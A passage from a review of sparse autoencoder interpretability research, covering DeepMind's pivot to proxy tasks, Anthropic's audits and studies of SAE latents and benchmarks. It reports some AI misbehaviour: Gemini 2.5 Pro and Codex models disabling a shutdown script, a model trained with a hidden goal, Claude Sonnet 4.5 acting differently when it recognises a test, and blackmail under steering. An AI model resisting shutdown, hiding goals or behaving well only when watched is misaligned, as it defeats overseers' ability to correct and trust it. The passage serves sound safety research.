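
Some of the main objections came from an exchange on X, which Marks copied into the comments under the post. Tom McGrath of Goodfire wrote that he valued unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, because it was the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that people had hoped SAEs would not only find unknown concepts but also represent them crisply and break the model's activations down completely. He still thought SAEs were promising for finding unknown concepts, and said the experiment had tested the other two hopes.

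Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE broke down activations perfectly, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is a claim about classifiers more than about SAEs. This is a good objection to the results for probes on a few latents, and the team conceded much of it by being unsure about an ideal SAE. It applies less to the probe on the full reconstruction. A complete breakdown of the activations would have left nothing useful in the reconstruction error, so the loss of 0.048 is evidence that the breakdown was incomplete.

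Marks also argued that the linear probe's success should lower people's expectations of interpretability as a whole. He doesn't count using a probe only as a classifier, without studying the direction it finds, as interpretability. Conmy replied that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work. But he still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them.

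Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. He had co-written a study that did this for a classifier trained to guess people's occupations from their biographies, using data in which occupation and gender were correlated. The researchers removed the latents that seemed to be about gender, without using any labelled examples that separated gender from occupation. Marks acknowledged that the task was easier than he had thought, because deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well too. Kantamneni and colleagues had also tried dropping latents that looked irrelevant, with little benefit.

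In a longer comment, Marks said he thought that people who had counted on SAEs to produce a complete and accurate list of a model's features should change their minds a good deal. He himself had never expected to need such a list. He wrote that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

That is close to the team's own reason for running the experiment, but Marks and the team disagreed about where to look for the usefulness. Marks thought most of the value would come from cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the worrying behaviour. For example, a model that tells people what it believes and a model that tells them what it thinks they believe will look the same in the data if people can only label the answers they themselves think are correct. Detecting harmful intent is different because DeepMind could easily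 assemble thousands of labelled prompts. Another commenter doubted that a lack of suitable data would often be a problem in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

Another commenter objected that the task had started from a human concept. SAEs are supposed to find the concepts a model uses, and the model's notion of harm may differ slightly from the one in the benchmarks. If a latent matched the model's notion exactly and agreed with the benchmark labels 98% of the time, it would score lower than a probe trained on those labels, even though it would be the better guide to what the model is doing. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

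This is a serious problem for anyone using the experiment to judge whether latents match the model's features. But it does little to defend SAEs as detectors, because a company that monitors its users wants to catch what people consider harmful. Peng, Movva and colleagues later made a related distinction in *Position*. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones.

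The same commenter thought that an SAE probe was bound to do worse than a probe on activations, because latents contain less information than activations and are almost a linear function of them. But the relationship isn't always close to linear. Suppose a model stores two concepts in a single number, +1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for neither. A linear probe on that number can't detect "either concept", because one cutoff can't separate both ends from the middle. If an SAE has a latent for each concept, a linear probe can detect "either concept" by adding the two latents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues more generally that when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a boundary that is straight in terms of the concepts can become curved in terms of the activations. An ideal SAE could therefore beat a linear probe on activations at some tasks, but harmful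 intent was evidently not one of them, at least in DeepMind's data.

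## How the interpretability field responded

In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team said it didn't think everyone should stop working on SAEs. By the end of the year, it was asking other researchers to change direction too. On 1 December, Nanda and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which the team gave up its ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks.

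### DeepMind's call for proxy tasks

The team's broader aim is to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. It recommends starting a project from a "North Star", a stepping stone towards that aim. The systems that matter most don't exist yet, so researchers also need a proxy task they can measure on today's models. If the North Star is to find hidden goals in future systems, for example, the proxy task could be to give a model a secret goal and see whether people who don't know it can find it. A proxy is good enough if success at it would convince researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

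The team thought it should have worked this way on SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, which it now called one of its "significant tactical errors". A perfect reconstruction would be very useful, but nobody expected one, and the researchers couldn't say what a smaller error would let them do. Suppose one SAE captures 80% of the variation in a model's activations and another captures 85%. If information about harmful intent accounts for 1% of the variation, the better SAE might still miss all of it. Google DeepMind says that in the six months after the paper by Bricken and colleagues, it learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable, and that it learned far more from practical tasks such as probing and unlearning.

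The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first: prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. Its main example is a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and could disable a script meant to shut it down. Gemini sometimes disabled the script even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to examine the model's internals. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

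The researchers called on people in industry and universities to join them. They suggested that anyone following their curiosity stop after about two weeks and look for a proxy task that could confirm their findings. They extended their criticism of SAEs to related methods such as transcoders, but were still enthusiastic about using SAEs to look for evidence that a model is scheming. However, they didn't think this work was neglected, and expected it to be much easier to make a large difference by studying models that reason before answering.

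### Objections and answers

One commenter, whom others in the thread call Richard, thought that this way of choosing projects would steer people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed those theories, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. In a later reply, he worried that pragmatic projects might drift from making models safer towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from small improvements.

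The team had anticipated the main objection, that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries. It accepted this possibility and wanted some of the field to continue such research, though its members disagreed about how much. But it expected that too many people were already choosing this research because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic. That argument depends on how many people are doing each kind of work. The team says most of the field favours curiosity-driven science but finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. David Bau, an interpretability researcher who commented on the team's draft, published a longer reply, *In Defense of Curiosity*.

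Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. Such a detector would do well on a benchmark full of these admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. DeepMind had nearly made a similar mistake with the question marks in its harmful-intent data. The team proposes to keep looking for ways that doing well on the proxy could fail to serve the real goal, and to change the proxy when that happens.

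A commenter argued that writing the start of a model's answer for it works well for extracting secrets today, but that a more capable model may recognise the trick. Researchers who choose methods by their results on current models could therefore pick one that will soon stop working. The commenter suggested training models to know about such tricks and testing methods on those models. Someone who appears to be one of the post's authors agreed that this could test a specific expectation about future models, but preferred to test on behaviour that had arisen naturally in a real model.

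The bluntest response came from Dan Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research priorities. He thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He blamed the field's long commitment to the approach partly on excessive admiration for Chris Olah, a founder of the field. Many readers disagreed with the comment.

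Hendrycks published his doubts early. But the methods that beat SAEs included linear probes and steering, which also work on a model's internals, so someone who had avoided all research on internals in 2021 would have missed those too. The results since then are stronger evidence against one ambitious plan for interpretability than against studying models' internals.

The team also responded to the suspicion that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google, saying that it had a lot of autonomy and that people outside the AI companies had argued for much the same approach. It agreed that it was giving up in a strict sense, since it no longer aimed at complete reverse-engineering, but it didn't think its actual goal required that.

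### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results for known concepts but remain hopeful about using SAEs to find unknown ones. They call a concept unknown if it is the answer to a researcher's question, even if the idea itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on a headline.

There are far too many possible concepts to try one by one. An SAE reduces them to a long but searchable list, and its latents are often precise. A latent for rabbits can show that a model is about to write "rabbit", which a latent for animals in general would not.

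Their best evidence is a study by Movva and colleagues of what in a text predicts a measured outcome, such as how many people click on a headline or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. They picked the latents that best predicted the outcome and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks.

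This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the same procedure without an SAE. It also did better than asking a language model for ideas, sorting the texts into topics, or counting short phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Unlike the study of names in Gemma 2, this study compared an SAE with other ways of making the discovery. It isn't independent evidence, though, because Rajiv Movva is also one of the two lead authors on the paper by Peng and colleagues.

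An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines are about protests, and a latent is active on 60 of those 100. Used as a detector, it would miss 40% of the protest headlines. But a researcher who reads the 60 can guess that their shared topic is protests, then label all 1,000 headlines for that topic and compare the 100 with the rest. The latent's misses don't affect that comparison, because the labelling doesn't use the latent.

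The same check protects against coincidences, which are unavoidable when testing many latents. If a researcher tests 1,000 latents unrelated to clicks, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold for significance by chance. Researchers therefore need to test the hypotheses on headlines they did not use to choose the latents.

Peng and colleagues list several other discoveries. One group compared two versions of the language model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Movva and colleagues examined the human judgements that developers use to train chat models, and found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer would want to know about both preferences before training on the data, but might not have thought to look for them.

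The distinction fits most of the failures, but that doesn't mean SAEs will beat simpler methods at discovery. The secret word in the Taboo experiments was an unknown concept, yet the SAE did no better there than the logit lens. Gemini's behaviour in the shutdown test also had an unknown cause, and DeepMind found it by reading the model's reasoning. SAEs need to beat these methods too, and language models that can read thousands of transcripts are a much stronger alternative than they were in 2023.

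Peng and colleagues don't rule out better results on known concepts either, citing the steering results of Arad and colleagues and evidence that SAEs can be competitive once cost is considered. They also acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case the distinction would be no reason to do more SAE research.

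They and Google DeepMind mostly agree on the facts. DeepMind calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but says that once researchers know what they want to study, they do better to build a dataset for it. Nanda himself co-authored a toolkit for analysing data with SAEs, published in the same month as the call for pragmatism.

### Anthropic's audits

Anthropic used SAEs in audits, which search a model for problems that nobody has specified beforehand. In March 2025, the month of DeepMind's decision, Marks and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers to find it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, one team had no SAEs but could search the training data and write the start of the model's answers. It found the goal by starting an answer as if it were a private note about what the model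 should avoid mentioning. Another team, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, did not find the goal.

In a later comparison of eight techniques by people who already knew the goal, analysing the training data and reading SAE latents worked best. Searching the data for keywords helped only people who knew roughly what to look for, and Peng and colleagues would expect an SAE to be useful when people don't know that. But one team succeeded without SAEs, so they weren't necessary. The team that failed lacked several things besides SAEs, so its failure doesn't show how much an SAE would have helped.

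DeepMind's researchers admired the exercise but doubted how far it would apply to a real case. A small part of the training data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for them. A model that had developed a goal by accident might not have been trained on any such documents.

Anthropic also used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how active latents influence one another and the model's output. Peng and colleagues describe an example in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet, ending the first line with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". As soon as the model had written the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. The model had apparently selected the rhyme before starting the second line, and the researchers supported this interpretation by intervening on its activations.

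They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One latent represented adding a number near 40 to a number near 50, which gives a rough total. Another represented a last digit of 5, since 6 and 9 make 15, and together the two give 95. Few people would have guessed that the model splits the problem this way, so it would have been hard to train a probe for either concept. DeepMind counts planning in advance among the genuine discoveries of this kind of research, and says that anyone with transcoders available should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool.

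SAEs did less well in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it identified a situation as a test. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

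The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. DeepMind's researchers say that in 2024 they would have predicted the opposite, because awareness of being tested is the kind of abstract concept SAEs were supposed to isolate. Nanda began a talk about the team's new approach with this case.

The 8% figure is hard to interpret because a direction found this way may contain more than one concept. Suppose one number in an activation measures awareness of a test and another measures caution, and the activations for the two prompts differ by (2, 1). Subtracting this difference from an activation of (3, 2) leaves (1, 1). The model is now less aware of the test and less cautious, and either change could make it misbehave. DeepMind's researchers raise a similar possibility, that the direction itself induced the bad behaviour, but they don't think it happened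 here. A direction that better isolated test awareness would help to show which change was responsible, and people had hoped SAEs would provide such directions.

The case also complicates DeepMind's argument for proxy tasks, because DeepMind's leading example of pragmatic research came from the kind of curiosity Richard was defending. The work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without having this effect, so the team had to explore further to understand why. Lindsey told DeepMind that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful before then. DeepMind replies, perhaps rightly, that his team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where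 there is more to discover by chance.

### Where the laboratories stood in 2026

Anthropic was still using SAEs in mid-2026. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, an informal bulletin from the company's interpretability team, call them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour in its models. Researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for active latents. These may point to something more general, such as distress or awareness of being tested. Researchers can then use the latents as probes on other transcripts or build attribution graphs from them.

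In practice, they found this "unwieldy". An SAE gives a separate set of latents for every token, so a 300-token answer with 70 active latents per token produces 21,000 activations to look through. Many of them concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. Der and colleagues tried averaging the residual stream over the whole answer and training an SAE on the averages, which reduces the 21,000 activations to about 70.

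They tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In one example, Qwen wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the new SAE's description of an answer to the ordinary SAE's 77% of the time. The ordinary SAE was better for picking the right answer from ten, at 95% against 74%, probably because its latents often correspond to specific words.

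Both comparisons are between two kinds of SAE. By DeepMind's standard, the new SAE should also be compared with a language model that reads only the transcript, which would probably detect that 95 contains a 9. An SAE would be more valuable where the text contains no such clues.

Such cases may be getting more common. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. DeepMind understood the shutdown test by reading Gemini's reasoning, which will work less often if models write out less of their thinking. The simplest method that works may then be one that reads activations. That would be a reason to keep developing such methods,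 though not necessarily SAEs.

Lindsey also announced a change much like DeepMind's. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations into why models had misbehaved. SAEs were one of the main tools for the older plan. They can still be useful in an investigation, but researchers can choose any other method that might explain what the model did. One alternative, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in their own edition of *Circuits Updates*, reads concepts from each layer through a single linear map.

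Goodfire, which had defended SAEs after DeepMind's decision, now questions the original reason for using them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly without first untangling them. Cammarata thinks most neurons make sense once you see how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responds to an arbitrary mixture of text.

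In preliminary work on the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that, if you count positive and negative activity separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons on its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact figures depend on how weak an activation you count and what you regard as a single job.

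A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise finds that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Tom McGrath, who had argued for unsupervised learning in the exchange with Nanda, co-wrote it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites the paper's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

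If Goodfire is right, researchers could avoid training SAEs and the reconstruction error they introduce, since neurons are already part of the model. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But a high share of neurons with clear descriptions is the kind of result that made SAEs look promising in 2023. Researchers later compared SAEs with linear probes, prompting and steering on a practical task, and they will need to do the same for neurons.

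## Tests of whether the latents reflect what the model learned

Interpretability scores were the evidence that people could understand Gemma Scope's latents, but even an SAE with random weights had scored above zero on one of them. Several groups have since tested how well an SAE can score without finding anything the model learned. Others have trained the same SAE twice to see whether the same latents appear, or tested the benchmarks for comparing SAEs.

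### Random models and random SAEs

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it can't find learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such models as a control. They took Pythia models, which are open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced all the weights with noise that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained SAEs on both the original and random models. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE and used the labels to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the right ones.

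On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions mostly overlapped. The gap was wider on the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that these scores easily distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random starting activation every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

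That last control suggests why random models score well. A random network still computes similar activations each time it processes the same word, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. In one randomised model, a latent's strongest activations were all on the word "tasks". A label that mentions tasks is correct, but it describes the text more than what the model does with it.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, looking for a difference that the scores didn't show. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their labels well. The SAEs had therefore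 found something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but the average interpretability score didn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues direct their criticism at the scores and recommend random models as a routine control.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and made part of the SAE random. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. In a third, the directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

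| SAE | Variation explained | Interpretability | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on interpretability and detection. In the editing test, the researchers copied latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

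Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random versions match fully trained SAEs, but they base this on the best random version for each test. No single random version matched the trained SAE on every test. They repeated the comparison at another layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B. The fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

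The version that came closest was also not fully random. Its latents had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. A latent that combines 0.8 of its random direction with 0.6 of a feature at right angles to it meets that rule, and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Training could therefore still move every latent substantially towards a real feature. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, the highest possible similarity to the feature in this example fell to about 0.31. Detection then scored 0.64 and editing 0.68, so the objection weakens their result but doesn't overturn it.

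Two of the three versions also had a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Interpretability and detection scores depend mostly on when latents are active. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The experiment shows that good scores on these tests don't prove that training found meaningful directions. The researchers describe it as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

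A successful edit can also mislead by changing the model's answer through part of an activation that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov, Lange and Nanda that works roughly as follows. Suppose the first number in an activation is +1 or −1 depending on some fact, but no later layer uses it. The second number is always zero, but changing it would affect later layers. Copying the component along (0.71, 0.71) from the activation (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the model's answer changes.

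Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and each SAE was given the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variation. But three of the four designs, including Gemma Scope's JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered almost all of them and the other designs almost none. On Gemma's real activations, however, TopK was no easier to tell apart from its random versions than the other designs were from theirs.

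### Training the same SAE twice

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

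Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on a small Pythia model shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. If anything, these figures overstate the overlap. An equal mixture of two features at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them, so a comparison of decoder directions can count a composite as the same latent as one of its parts.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Latents found in many runs had better labels on average, but some that appeared only once were also interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would have found.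 The overlap between SAEs increased with longer training and decreased with width.

Gemma Scope can't be used to check this because all its SAEs started from the same random seed, as DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose. The shared seed also affects one of Nanda's open questions, whether researchers can match latents between layers. Balagansky and colleagues had reported doing this with Gemma Scope, but Paulo and Belrose think the result probably depends on the seed.

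Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely, because those who don't have to relabel the latents after every training run and can't tell a discovery from an effect of the starting weights. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. That figure is the average similarity of the pairs, while the 30% is the share that pass a threshold, so the two figures can both be true. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would count as shared.

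Their optimism also rests on a theorem. Suppose every activation is an exact combination of k features, and no two different combinations of k features give the same activation. Then any two SAEs that rebuild the activations perfectly with k latents must have the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

n = k × C(d, k)²

activations, where d is the width and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of d. In the researchers' toy experiment, with 16 features of which three were active, n is 940,800. TopK needed only 50,000 examples to come close to the true features, with an average similarity of 0.97. For an SAE like the one in Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope demo, with 16,000 latents and 71 active, n has nearly 400 digits. No real SAE rebuilds activations perfectly either. The theorem shows that a dictionary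 larger than the activation can be unique in principle, which some researchers had doubted, but it doesn't promise that Gemma Scope's dictionaries are.

The amount of training data affects which latents an SAE learns much more than it affects the usual scores. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens. But for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched those of the SAE trained on all the data, and 29% did at 50 million. Two SAEs can thus reconstruct activations about equally well with almost entirely different latents. The researchers suggest choosing the amount of data to suit the purpose, and checking that latents recur before making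 claims about them.

The differences between runs may matter less than they appear to from these percentages. A study by Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and that groups of them cover the same parts of the space in each run. Similarly, two pairs of axes at different angles can cover the same plane. Someone who uses the whole group loses little, but a label on one latent may describe an arbitrary choice of axis.

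Researchers who want a definitive list of features also have to choose a width. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask and colleagues, tested whether latents are the smallest units and found that a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, could break them down into more specific parts. In the earlier example, the meta-SAE would rewrite the "red triangle" direction (0.6, 0.8) as 0.6 of "red" plus 0.8 of "triangle". Feature splitting in wider SAEs also suggests that latents are not the smallest units. No width so far has given a final set of units, and Paulo and Belrose, who discuss this work, recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up a model's activations.

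### Latents that miss their own concept

In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a more specific fault called feature absorption. Suppose the first number in an activation indicates whether a word begins with L, and the second whether the word is "lion". The activation for "lamp" is (3, 0), and for "lion" it is (3, 4). An SAE could use one latent for L, with the direction (1, 0), and another for "lion", with the direction (0, 1). "Lion" activates both latents, so at a penalty of 0.5 per active latent, its total penalty is 1.0.

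But if the "lion" latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild (3, 4) on its own, with a penalty of 0.5. The same saving favoured the "red triangle" latent, which had the drawback that triangles come in other colours. The "lion" latent has no such drawback, because "lion" always begins with L. The L latent now has to stay off for "lion", so its encoder can subtract three-quarters of the second number from the first, which gives 3 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion".

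Someone who reads the L latent's strongest examples will see "lamp", "ladder" and "letter", and will reasonably label it "begins with L". Those examples don't show that "lion" is missing. The model still has the information, and a linear probe that reads only the first number gets 3 for both words. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against taking an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem.

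In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for missed cases, whatever the cause. They took 15 passages that activated a latent, had a language model write ten similar passages, and counted how many of those activated it. They gave the language model no label for the latent, only the passages, so a bad label couldn't affect the result.

They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested did well. But of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 missed half or more of the new passages, and 23 of those missed at least four-fifths. People who judged a sample of missed passages rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples.

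So about 6% of these highly interpretable latents are unreliable, which is a problem for using them as detectors but not a general failure. The true rate may be higher, because Tian and colleagues could only test latents that were active often enough and still responded to shortened passages. This excluded 79% of the latents they sampled and probably favoured simple ones. On average, latents in wider SAEs also missed more, both in Gemma Scope and across seven other SAE designs.

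### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers who design a new SAE usually compare it with older ones on SAEBench. The benchmark covers reconstruction, absorption and unlearning, as well as how well latents detect concepts, match their labels and support precise edits. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether SAEBench scores can be trusted. He ran the tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the tests' random seed. He used the spread of the scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to rank them reliably.

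| Test | What it measures | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | Whether one latent can detect a concept | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | The same | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic interpretability | Whether a label predicts when the latent is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact and spares others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
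| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Whether removing latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Whether removing one class's latents harms only that class's classifier | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last test, an SAE would have to score almost twice the average before anyone could be confident that it was better. Korznikov and colleagues' detection scores of 0.72 and 0.69 also differ by less than the 0.035 needed for that confidence on the standard version of sparse probing. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the scores may still be close partly because the test can't separate good SAEs from slightly worse ones.

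Chanin also ran the tests repeatedly during training, when an SAE should be improving. When enough latents were removed, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial activations with known features, SAEs that recovered the features better could also score worse on spurious correlation removal. He concludes that nobody should use either test to evaluate SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues included both in their study of training data, so those parts of their results deserve little weight.

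The other tests could distinguish very different SAEs but had trouble with similar ones. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only seven of the 34 measurements showed a difference between versions that was clearly more than chance, and four of those seven were about reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best with each seed, so someone who trained each version only once could easily publish an improvement that came from luck.

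The most reliable test was sparse probing on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin thinks other tests would improve if they also used many more datasets.

### A few very large activations

Even reconstruction, the steadiest measurement, can be misleading. Many language models produce extremely large activation values at a few tokens, often the first one, and later layers direct attention to those tokens when no others are relevant. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these values caused a single direction to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations in the middle layers of ten models.

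An SAE that rebuilds this one direction well will look excellent whatever it does with the rest. If w is the direction's share of the variation and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

share missed outside that direction ≈ share missed overall ÷ (1 − w)

If w is 0.97 and the SAE misses 0.6% of the variation overall, it misses 0.006 ÷ 0.03 = 20% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the overall variation but missed 33% of the part outside that direction.

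The large values also distort rankings of which latents matter most. Researchers often rank latents by how much removing each one worsens the model's text predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent with that direction can reconstruct the activation at a value of 10. Two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also reconstruct it at 6.25 each, because their second components cancel. Infinitely many pairs would work, and each training run may produce a different one. Removing one latent of the pair leaves (5, −3.75) or (5, 3.75), whose large second component the model never produced. When the researchers removed only the part of each latent outside the dominant direction, they reproduced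 88% to 100% of the average damage in four models. The latents ranked highly largely because removing them stopped these parts from cancelling.

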